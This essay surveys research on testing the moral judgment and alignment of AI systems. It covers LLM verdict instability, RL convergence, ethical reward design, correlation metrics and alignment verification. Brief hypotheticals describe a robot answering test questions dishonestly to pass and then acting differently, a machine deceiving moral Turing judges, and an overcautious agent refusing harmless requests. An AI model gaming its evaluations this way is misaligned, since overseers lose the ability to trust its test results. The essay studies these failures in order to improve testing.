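Rewording a dilemma without changing its facts should not change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged who was at fault: the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one. On a smaller sample, the researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict.

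| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| Adding a persuasive cue, such as friends' support for the narrator | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's style | 24.3% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions | 22.5% |
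| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva are too generous to the models in treating the 7.5% as noise. They do so because the models gave inconsistent answers on 8.3% of the original posts when asked three times. But the 8.3% counts every post on which the three answers weren't all the same, while the 7.5% compares one answer with the most common of three. When answers split two to one, only one of the three differs from the majority, so the comparable noise is probably well below 8.3%. GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers on only 3.9% of posts but changed its verdict after 7.3% of the small edits.

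The larger effect of retelling the story is harder to dismiss. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict. But some of the effect may come from the instructions, which the researchers say they tailored to the way each version presents the story.

Some of the changes in the table may be relevant. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. This could be a failure of stability, or the models could have been responding to evidence, since a man who is sure he did nothing wrong may be a little less considerate than one who asks.

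The changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases. Verdicts that no one was at fault were especially likely to change, though the study gives two different rates for them, 30% and 54%. This fits the argument about thresholds, since a small push changes a decision most easily when the options are nearly tied. That argument doesn't justify the models' inconsistency, because it concerns small changes in the facts, and most of these edits were meant to leave the relevant facts unchanged. But it does suggest that a flip in a close case is less serious than a flip in a clear one.

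Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, did find shifts in clear cases. They placed short, unrelated stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral scenarios. In scenarios with an obviously better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories cut the average probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose that option by over 30%. Llama-3.2-3B is a very small model, and pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability, so much of the drop may come from extra text of any kind. GPT-4.1 was much steadier. Some psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who seem more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics question the experiments.

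Newer models may be more stable, but the evidence is limited. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings of at least nine of the ten dilemmas. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so these results can't show an improvement on the 7.5% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

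Madur also varied details such as race, religion, age, occupation and criminal history, which is close to a direct test of individual fairness. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in three of ten scenarios and GPT-5.5 in two. With reasoning on, each changed its verdict in one. A change would be hard to defend if only the person's race had changed, but a criminal record might matter in some scenarios, so the counts alone don't show how many of these changes were unfair.

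It may be fairly easy to make a model more stable. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that putting four carefully chosen examples in their small model's prompt did more than their training to stop it changing its verdict when the options were reversed. In ambiguous cases, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 14.3% to 2.1%. Arbitrary examples cut it to 4.3%, but the model still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before.

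## Does an agent that learns settle on the right decisions?

A learning agent changes its decisions as it gains experience, so a proof about its behaviour today may not hold next month. Convergence is the property that would rule this out. Upreti and colleagues state it as a limit, where D is a decision, C a context and t the time:

lim P(Dₜ₊₁ = D | Cₜ = C) = 1 as t → ∞

The agent comes ever closer to making the same decision every time in that context, but the formula does not specify which decision. A robot that always keeps secrets, starting on its first day, satisfies the formula without learning anything. Upreti and colleagues expect convergence to lead to "stable, ethically sound behavior", but convergence ensures only that the behavior becomes stable.

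### What a proof of convergence needs

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and looks for the policy that earns the most. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every attempt, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the result:

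new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is the reward it has just received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and α is the learning rate. For a finite number of situations, mathematicians have proved that the estimates converge to the true values under three main conditions:

1. The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
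2. The learning rate shrinks, but not too fast. The rates must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
3. The environment stays fixed, so the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of each outcome.

The care robot shows why the learning rate matters. Suppose a missed dose is dangerous for half of a group of patients, and the robot always finds out afterwards whether it was. Alerting the doctor is worth 6 points if the missed dose is dangerous and −4 if it isn't, an average of 1. Waiting is worth 0, so the robot should alert. If the learning rate α is 1/n for the nth patient, the robot's estimate of the value of alerting is the average of the results so far. This average tends to 1, so it eventually stays above 0, and from then on the robot always alerts.

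If α is always 0.1, recent patients always count heavily, and a run of harmless cases can push the estimate below 0. The robot would wrongly wait with about one patient in five, however long it had been learning. If α instead halved with each patient, the first few patients would largely fix the estimate for good.

Each condition excludes many practical cases. A hospital can't let a robot repeatedly try staying silent with dying patients to see what happens. The robot could practise in a simulator, but the proof would then apply only to the simulator. Real contexts also rarely repeat exactly, so most agents have to generalise from similar ones, often with a neural network in place of a table of estimates. The proof for tables doesn't carry over to neural networks in general. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, note that deep Q-learning,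 the neural-network version, often fails to converge to an optimum. Their review covers several dozen papers on ethical reinforcement learning and lists only six that contain a mathematical proof.

A shrinking learning rate makes an agent slow to notice change. Suppose the care robot has averaged the results of 1,000 patients when the hospital switches to a safer drug, and a missed dose is now dangerous only 20% of the time. Alerting is then worth −2 on average, but the robot needs about 500 more patients before its average falls below 0. With a constant rate of 0.1, it would typically need about four. The third condition rules out such a change. It also rules out patients who learn to hide missed doses from a robot that reports them, and other agents that are learning at the same time.

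Even an agent that meets all three conditions may not satisfy the formula. Many agents choose at random some of the time so that they keep trying every action. If the care robot picks one of its two options at random in 10% of cases and otherwise takes the better one, it takes the better one 95% of the time and never improves on that. The robot could make random choices less and less often, as long as it still made infinitely many of them. But an agent that randomises on purpose, such as one that tosses a coin between two patients with equal claims, never meets the property as stated, even if its policy stopped changing long ago. A better version would require the probability of each decision to settle at some value. Upreti and colleagues' description of their formula, that the probability "becomes stable", fits this version better than the formula does.

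### Making the ethical policy pay

The reversed care robot, which alerts only when danger is unlikely, could satisfy every condition above. Q-learning finds whatever policy earns the most reward, so proving that an agent settles on good decisions also requires a proof about the rewards. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives such a proof under certain assumptions.

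They give an agent with its own task three kinds of reward. The individual reward is for the task. The normative reward, which is never positive, penalises breaking moral requirements. The evaluative reward, which is never negative, is for praiseworthy actions. For each kind of reward, the value of a policy is the total the agent can expect to collect by following it.

An ethical policy, by their definition, has the highest possible normative value and also the highest possible evaluative value. An ethical-optimal policy is an ethical policy that does at least as well at the agent's own task as any other ethical policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then combine the rewards into one:

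individual reward + w × (normative reward + evaluative reward)

The "ethical embedding" problem is to find a weight w so large that every policy that maximises this combined reward is ethical-optimal. They prove that such a weight exists whenever there is at least one ethical policy. The idea is that an unethical policy can win only by doing better at the task, and its advantage there is finite. It also has a lower ethical value, meaning the sum of its normative and evaluative values. The ethical-optimal policy therefore overtakes it once

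w > (its lead on the task) ÷ (its shortfall in ethical value)

When there are finitely many situations and actions, there are also finitely many policies that don't randomise. One of these thresholds is therefore the largest, and any weight above it is enough.

A large enough weight on ethical value always selects an ethical-optimal policy, because no other policy has a higher ethical value. The earlier example in which no weights selected a motion sensor doesn't count against this method, because the sensor was a compromise between safety and privacy rather than an extreme.

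Checking every policy would take too long, since even 10 situations with three actions each allow 59,049 of them. The algorithm therefore computes only the policies that are best for some positive w, finds the ethical-optimal ones among them, and solves the inequalities for w.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues try this on a game in which a piece of garbage blocks an agent's way. The agent gets 20 points at its destination and loses a point for each step before that. It also loses 10 if it throws the garbage at another agent and gains 10 if it puts the garbage in a bin. Three policies are best for some weight. (Their values are lower than the raw points might suggest because later rewards count for less.)

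| Policy | Task | Norms | Praise | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | **3.67** | −0.33 | −2.43 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent, but doesn't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | **2.27** | 2.27 |
| Ethical: uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 | **2.29** |

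Comparing the last two policies gives the smallest sufficient weight. The Ethical policy is 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68 points behind on the task and 2.4 ahead on praise, so it scores higher overall when w is above 1.68 ÷ 2.4 = 0.7. At exactly 0.7 the two tie, and an agent could learn either. The Ethical policy overtakes the Unethical one at a lower weight, about 0.33. When the researchers set w to 0.71 and trained an agent by Q-learning, it learned to use the bin.

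### What the guarantee assumes

At w = 0.71, the Ethical policy scores only 0.024 points more than the Regimented one, about 1% of its total. The theorem covers agents that find the best policy, so an agent that comes within 2% of the best might not put the garbage in the bin. A larger weight would widen the gap, but *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) reports that too large a weight can stop agents from learning their own tasks.

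The theorem also takes the ethical rewards as given, so if hitting the other agent earned praise, the theorem would equally guarantee that the agent learns to throw garbage. The definition of an ethical policy involves a moral choice too. The Regimented agent breaks no norm, yet it counts as unethical because it could have done something more praiseworthy. Many philosophers think that some good actions go beyond duty and that it isn't wrong to leave them undone.

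The most restrictive assumption is that an ethical policy exists, meaning a single policy that does best on both norms and praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues link this assumption to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose the care robot loses points for revealing a secret but earns praise for the harm this prevents. No policy does best on both, because staying silent is best for norms and telling is best for praise. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this case, or to some of the other dilemmas that make machine ethics hard.

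A later extension by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, may help with such conflicts because it handles several values in a chosen order. They test it on an agent that pursues safety, comfort and achievement (its own task), and the agent behaves differently under different orderings.

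Mayoral-Macau and colleagues extend the method to groups of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. They point out that the earlier guarantees assumed agents that observe everything and learn an optimal policy, which limited the guarantees to small problems. Their version first produces a reference policy for the group by training the agents to put ethical reward strictly before individual reward. It then uses a binary search to find a weight under which that policy earns the most reward. In a food-gathering game too large for the exact method, agents trained with the resulting reward learned to help one another, so the whole group survived.

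The researchers approximate the reference policy with neural networks, which they acknowledge lack theoretical guarantees in this setting. With several learners, the target is also weaker, because it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A game can have several of these equilibria, and the definition of an ethical environment in the 2025 work requires only that at least one be ethical, so the agents might settle into one that is not.

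### All twenty runs settled on the wrong route

Ethical embedding uses a weighted sum, so designers can use an ordinary learning method with a known proof. Designers who prefer a rule with a minimum score lose that advantage, because the value of an action then depends on more than the rewards still to come. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, January 2024) studies what can go wrong. Its experiments weren't about ethics, but they show unusually clearly the difference between settling on decisions and settling on good ones.

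In the game Space Traders, an agent flies from planet A to planet B with cargo and returns with the payment. For each leg it can take an indirect route, which is slow but always safe; a direct route, which is faster and succeeds 90% of the time; or a teleporter, which is instant and succeeds 85% of the time. The agent should be as quick as possible while completing at least 88% of its missions. The best policy is to go out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Going out indirectly and returning directly succeeds equally often but takes 19.9 units.

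Ding and colleagues ran a version of Q-learning adapted for several objectives 20 times, with 20,000 missions in each run.

| Version of the game | Learning rate | Runs that ended with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Constant | 1 of 20 |
| Original | Shrinking to zero | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for failed missions | Constant | 10 of 20 |
| Penalty for failed missions | Shrinking to zero | 20 of 20 |

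With the constant rate, the agents kept switching policies, and two runs ended with one that missed the 88% target. Shrinking the rate made all 20 runs settle on the slower policy.

The cause was the order of the decisions. An agent that has reached planet B ignores the missions that failed on the way there. The direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the target, so the agent takes it. At planet A, the agent therefore has to choose the indirect route, because two direct legs would succeed only 81% of the time. The penalty for failed missions fixed this by making an agent at planet B take the risk of the first leg into account.

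But when the researchers added one more stop on the direct route out, so that the penalty came later, none of 20 runs at the constant rate found the best policy. A new algorithm that tracked average results over all missions found it in 15 of 20 runs of the original game.

Space Traders evaluates an agent by its average over many missions. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) examines cases where the average is the wrong measure. Suppose one care robot wrongly reveals one secret every day, and another reveals ten on one day in ten. They have the same average, so no weighted sum of average scores can tell them apart. A hospital that thought revealing ten secrets in one day was much worse would have to look at the days separately, and a proof that an agent's average had converged would not help it choose between the robots.

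### Do people who reason well end up in the same place?

A reinforcement learner adjusts its decisions to fit rewards that someone else set. People who think about ethics also revise the standard they judge decisions by. They test principles against their judgments about cases, and give up one or the other when they conflict. John Rawls called the point at which the two agree "reflective equilibrium", and many philosophers think reaching it is the best justification a moral view can have.

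Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned this process into a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). A thinker in the model has a set of judgments and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores the pair on how well the theory accounts for the judgments, how systematic the theory is (roughly, how much follows from how few principles), and how faithful the judgments are to the ones the thinker began with. The thinker then alternates between two moves:

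1. Keep the judgments and adopt the theory that does best on account and systematicity.
2. Keep the theory and adopt the judgments that do best on account and faithfulness.

The process ends when neither move changes anything. If the thinker never swaps an option for one that scores the same, the process must end, because each change raises the total score and there are finitely many combinations.

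It need not end at the best combination, though. Suppose a nurse starts out thinking that the care robot should keep two patients' secrets, one about a missed dose and one about drinking. She considers two theories, with these invented total scores:

| | Keep both secrets | Tell the doctor both |
|---|---|---|
| "Respect confidences" | 6 | 0 |
| "Prevent serious harm" | 5 | 7 |

She starts from the judgment that the robot should keep both secrets, and adopts "Respect confidences" because it scores 6 and the alternative scores 5. Given that theory, she keeps her judgments, since changing them would lower the score from 6 to 0. She has reached an end point, although the combination in the opposite corner scores 7, because the process doesn't let her change her theory and her judgments at once.

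Where people end up also depends on where they start. A colleague who starts by wanting the doctor to know about both patients could end with "Prevent serious harm", and neither of them would have made a mistake by the rules of the model. If two theories tie, even the same starting point can lead to different end points. So convergence in this model means only that each thinker settles on an answer, which may differ from other people's. The faithfulness score also gives weight to whatever judgments people start with, including cruel ones.

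### Staying open to correction

Many people once accepted slavery, and their views on it may have been settled. An agent that learned its ethics from them and converged would have kept their error. This is a serious objection to convergence as a goal, because nobody can be confident that today's views are free of similar mistakes.

Convergence doesn't prevent an agent from responding to new facts. If the care robot learns that a patient has a heart condition, it is in a different context and can decide differently. Convergence is harder to reconcile with a moral correction, where people conclude that the old decision was wrong even though the facts haven't changed. Because the context is the same, the formula requires the agent to keep making that decision with a probability that approaches 1. Designers could count what people have told the robot as part of the context, but then the same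 context might never recur, and the property would have nothing to apply to.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, designs an agent that learns from moral correction. In her example, a delivery robot that has to cross a bridge passes a drowning person because it hasn't learned that this is a reason to stop. A "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, then tells the robot that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot adds a rule that it has a duty to save people in the water, and it can learn in the same way which of two conflicting duties comes first. A rule-based program played the judge in her experiments, so they don't show how the robot would respond to human judges who contradicted themselves.

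An agent like this could still satisfy a weaker kind of convergence, in which its decisions settle while the judge's standard stays the same and adjust within a stated number of cases if the standard changes. The number matters because the care robot that averaged all its past results needed about 500 patients to adjust to a safer drug, and it would be similarly slow to adjust to a change in its rewards. A constant learning rate would make the robot quick to correct, but its decisions would keep changing in close cases. It would probably be better to let the rate shrink and raise it again whenever an authorised person revises the standard. If the robot accepted corrections from anyone, its patients could teach it never to tell the doctor anything.

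## How can agreement with human judgment be tested?

Of the five properties, only alignment with human judgment exposes the reversed care robot, so a lot depends on how testers check it. Upreti and colleagues propose one condition:

Corr(D_model, D_human) > θ

An agent's decisions (D_model) can be tested against people's decisions in similar cases (D_human) by checking whether the correlation between them (Corr) meets a threshold (θ) fixed in advance. Upreti and colleagues do not specify the correlation function or the threshold. With the usual function, an agent can meet any threshold below 1 and still approve of everything people condemn.

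### High correlation, bad decisions

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion. The calculation uses how far each number is above or below the average of its own list, so a difference between the two averages does not affect the result.

Suppose people rate four acts on a scale where negative numbers mean wrong and positive numbers mean right, and a model rates each act 5 points higher than they do.

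| Act | People's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a patient | −4 | 1 |
| Reading a patient's letters | −2 | 3 |
| Ignoring a call bell for ten minutes | −1 | 4 |
| Lying to a patient about a test result | −3 | 2 |

The average rating is −2.5 for people and 2.5 for the model. In both columns, the ratings differ from their average by −1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The correlation is therefore exactly 1, even though people condemned all four acts and the model rated them all favorably.

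A model's correlation with human ratings stays the same if 5 is added to all its ratings, or if they are all multiplied by a positive number. Real models seem to do something like the multiplication. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, and 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. This is less worrying than adding 5 to everything, since an exaggerated rating of a bad act is still negative, but the correlation alone wouldn't show which kind of error a model was making.

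The best-known result of this kind has the same limitation. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person, so a model can get a high correlation largely by recognising that violence is worse than rudeness. The scenarios also came from earlier psychological studies, so the model may have seen some in training.

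Correlation can also mislead when the decisions are yes or no. Suppose people permit 500 acts and forbid another 500, and an agent agrees with them except that it permits five of the forbidden acts. The correlation is 0.99 whichever five acts they are, even if each would kill a patient. An agent that instead refused five harmless requests would also score 0.99, so no correlation threshold could reject the lethal agent and accept the overcautious one.

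Testers can avoid these problems by reporting more than one number. For ratings, they can add the average gap between the model and people (5 points in the example) and the share of acts that the model puts on the wrong side of zero (all of them). For decisions, they can list acts that the agent must never permit and require a perfect score on them. Even if an agent makes no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 300 mistakes in 100,000 decisions.

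The simplest alternative to correlation is the percentage of cases in which the agent and people agree, but this is easy to inflate. If doctors would want to hear about only 3% of missed doses, a robot that never tells them anything agrees with them 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The silent robot's kappa is 0 because its 97% agreement with the doctors is no more than expected from a robot that ignores the facts and always waits.

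### The same verdict for different reasons

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They worry that such evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments about curated scenarios. A model could match those judgments for reasons that would lead it to disagree with humans in other situations.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared people's and models' reasons as well as their verdicts. They took 500 short items from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral questions, with 100 from each of its five parts: commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models from the Gemma and GaMS families judged the same items.

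The three frontier models gave the same verdict as the majority of annotators on 88.9%, 88.7% and 88.3% of items respectively. The annotators' agreement with one another was 88.1%, but that figure compares pairs of individuals, whereas the models' figures compare a model with a majority. The similar percentages therefore do not show that these models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

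If every item had three yes-or-no verdicts, pairwise agreement of 88.1% means that the annotators split two to one on about 18% of items. The average annotator then sided with the majority about 94% of the time, though this figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. A fairer test would compare the models with individual annotators. A model that matched the majority 88.7% of the time could have matched individuals anywhere from about 83% to 90% of the time, depending on how it did on the split items. So the models may agree with individual annotators slightly more often than the annotators agree with each other, or noticeably less often.

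The kappas reported by Machidon and colleagues probably exaggerate the frontier models' advantage over the human annotators. They are 0.849 to 0.857 for the models against the majority, and 0.755 among the annotators. The models' kappas imply that chance alone would produce agreement only about 22% of the time, even though every question had two possible answers. The calculation probably pooled the differently named answers from all five parts of the benchmark. If chance agreement was really about 50%, the models' kappas would be roughly 0.77 or 0.78.

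For three parts of the benchmark, annotators and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. In the commonsense part, an annotator or model that judged an act wrong picked one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, keeping promises and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. If one selection is harm and respect, and another is harm and truthfulness, the overlap is 1/3.

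| Reasons compared | Among annotators | Among the three frontier models | Between annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense part (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, deontology part (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason for a judgment about justice (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

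The models' reasons overlap with people's at 0.350, compared with 0.420 between two annotators who judged the same act. Both figures are low even though verdicts match almost nine times in ten, which isn't surprising when an act can be harmful, disrespectful and dishonest at once. The gap of 0.07 is small, and it comes from at most 100 items and five annotators with a similar Central European background. The last column also pools the frontier models with the weaker open ones, so 0.350 isn't a result about Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT in particular. The overlap also falls when one side simply selects more reasons than the other. The gap therefore supports little more than the claim that the models' stated reasons differ from people's somewhat more than people's differ from each other.

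The direction of the differences is better evidence, because a difference that always goes the same way is unlikely to be noise. In the deontology part, a person has a duty and offers an excuse for not fulfilling it. In one case, he says he needn't pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. Every annotator and every model rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Over the whole part, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9% of the time), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did. Some of the difference may come from how the models interpret the "morally wrong" label, since stealing a car is morally wrong.

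Reasons matter because they affect what an agent does next. Suppose a nurse and a care robot both keep a patient's secret, the nurse because she promised and the robot because telling would upset him. After the patient dies, the robot tells his family because nothing can upset him now, while the nurse thinks the promise still holds.

Asking the robot for its reasons might not have revealed this, because, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons a model states may not be what produces its verdicts. Testers can instead add cases in which different reasons favour different actions, such as the one where the patient has died, and check what the agent decides.

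### A driving test for values

An agent might go wrong in a case its testers left out, however well they chose the others. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) works out when a short test can rule this out. The paper compares such a test to a driving test, in which an examiner watches someone drive for half an hour and then allows them to drive anywhere in the country.

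They assume that a person's values take the form of a reward function R, which gives a number to each state the agent can be in. Let V*(s) be the most reward that any policy can expect to collect starting from state s, and V(s) the amount that the robot's policy can expect, with both measured by the person's R. The robot is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

and exactly aligned if ε is 0.

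For the care robot, alerting is worth 10p − 4 and waiting is worth 0, where p is the chance of danger. Suppose a robot alerts only when p is above 0.5 instead of 0.4. Its worst mistake is to wait at p = 0.5, where waiting is worth 1 point less than alerting. The robot is therefore ε-aligned for ε = 1, but not for ε = 0.5.

This definition requires the condition to hold in every state, so 995 good decisions can't make up for the five lethal ones. It also takes into account how bad each mistake is, so a robot that differs from people only where the options are nearly tied can still pass.

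To draw conclusions about every state from a few answers, Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best by its own reward function, which may differ from the person's. Even with this assumption, it is not enough to check that the policy the person wants is optimal by the robot's reward function. A robot whose reward is zero in every state would pass this test because every policy is optimal for it, but it might follow a different policy from the one the person wants.

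The test therefore has to run the other way. Let OPT(R) be the set of all policies that are optimal by R. The aligned reward set contains every reward function R′ for which

OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

Anything optimal by the robot's standard must also be optimal by the person's. The all-zero reward fails this condition unless the person doesn't care what the robot does.

Two questions are enough to test the care robot. Suppose its estimate of p is always a multiple of 0.1, which gives 11 possible situations. Suppose also that it gets h points for averting danger and a points for overruling the patient, so alerting is worth hp + a. People's values are h = 10 and a = −4. A tester who doesn't know the robot's h or a asks whether it would rather alert or wait at p = 0.3, and then at p = 0.5.

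The right answers are to wait at 0.3 and alert at 0.5. If the robot gives them, then 0.3h + a is below 0 and 0.5h + a is above 0. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that 0.2h is above 0, so h is positive. Alerting therefore becomes more attractive to the robot as p rises, so it must wait at every level below 0.3 and alert at every level above 0.5. At 0.4 people's scores are tied, so either choice is fine. These two answers are therefore enough to prove that the robot is exactly aligned in all 11 situations.

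| Robot | h | a | Value of alerting at 0.3 | Value of alerting at 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −4 | −1 | 1 | Pass |
| Different scores, same decisions | 100 | −45 | −15 | 5 | Pass |
| Double weight on autonomy | 10 | −8 | −5 | −3 | Fail |
| Reversed | −10 | 4 | 1 | −1 | Fail |
| All-zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail (it has no preference) |

Brown and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot on a small grid should reach a green square, avoid wasting steps on white squares and stay out of blue water. Two questions are again enough, one to check that the robot prefers finishing to wandering over more white squares, and one to check that it prefers crossing white squares to crossing blue ones.

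### What the short test takes for granted

Two answers can settle 11 situations only because the tester assumes the robot is rational. If a programmer has added a special rule that makes it wait at p = 0.8, the robot isn't rational in the required sense. It would answer both questions correctly and then let a patient come to harm. Without the assumption, the tester would have to check all 11 situations. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) points out that checking every state is often impossible for a task such as driving, because there are too many.

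Brown and colleagues consider their biggest assumption to be that the robot's reward function is a weighted sum of features that the robot shares with the person. A weighted sum can still represent complicated rewards, because a feature can itself be a complicated function of the situation. It is harder to guarantee that the robot and the person share the same features. Suppose the care robot also loses points for waking a doctor at night, and the tester doesn't know this. If the tester asks both questions about daytime cases, the robot passes, even though it doesn't report dangerous missed doses after midnight. Brown and colleagues reply that newer methods let a robot notice when its features can't explain what a person tells it, and ask for the missing ones.

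The tester also needs to know the right answers, which come from the person's reward function. If that function is badly written, a robot that is perfectly aligned with it is not aligned with the person who wrote it. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* mentions work that found major flaws in reward functions people designed for autonomous driving and proposed eight sanity checks for such functions.

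The test also assumes that the robot answers honestly. A robot could say it would alert at 0.5 in order to pass, and then not do so. Testers could watch what it does instead, but then the proof no longer holds. The all-zero robot has no reason to prefer either action, so it might happen to wait at 0.3 and alert at 0.5. If it tosses a coin each time, it passes a single round with a probability of 1/4, and repeating the round ten times would almost certainly expose it. But if it always makes the same arbitrary choice in each situation, it could pass every round and still take either action at 0.8.

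Brown and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify exact alignment by observing actions alone. They offer three rules of thumb for choosing which states to observe:

- States where the best action is much better than the average one.
- States along the routes that would teach a learner the most about the person's reward function.
- States that correspond to the essential questions in the full test.

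In trials on random grids, the second rule was the most accurate. It needed more observations than the third and fewer than the first.

Most people can't write down a reward function for their values, so Brown and colleagues build the test from choices between pairs of options. In a driving simulator, the person sees two possible paths for a car and says which is better. When a computer program with a known reward function made the choices, the best tests sorted aligned robots from misaligned ones with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six questions. In a first pilot with real people's choices, accuracy was 72%. This result is preliminary, but it suggests that people's preferences don't fit the assumed form nearly as well as a program's do.

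Testers who can build the test environments themselves and see everything the robot would do in each need only two environments to establish ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same human reward function. The robot must still be rational, but its reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of known features. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, since nobody can build a hospital to arbitrary specifications.

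### Imitation or inspection?

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if judges can't tell a machine from a person in written conversation, the machine should count as thinking. In the moral Turing test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed in 2000, judges question a person and a machine about morality, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. The judges also see how the machine expresses itself, which they wouldn't if the test only compared its choices with an ethicist's.

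A machine can fail the moral Turing test by giving better answers than people do. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without identifying the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the source, they did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the test, possibly because its answers were better. Allen and his colleagues had foreseen this problem and suggested asking judges which of the two is less moral, a version that GPT-4 would seem to pass.

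Judges also rely on features unrelated to morality. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used justifications from two old models of the GPT-3.5 family. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. Their guesses depended partly on answer length, typing errors and words like "I". A developer could presumably raise a robot's score by training it to make typing errors, without improving how it treats patients.

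In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz reject imitation as a standard because a machine can pass by deceiving the judges or by giving good answers based on poor reasoning. The test also sets the bar at human performance when a machine might do better. They propose verification instead, which means designing a system whose decisions come from explicitly represented norms, so that people can inspect its reasoning and use it to predict what the system will do. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, add that the test examines how a machine talks about morality, although how it acts matters more.

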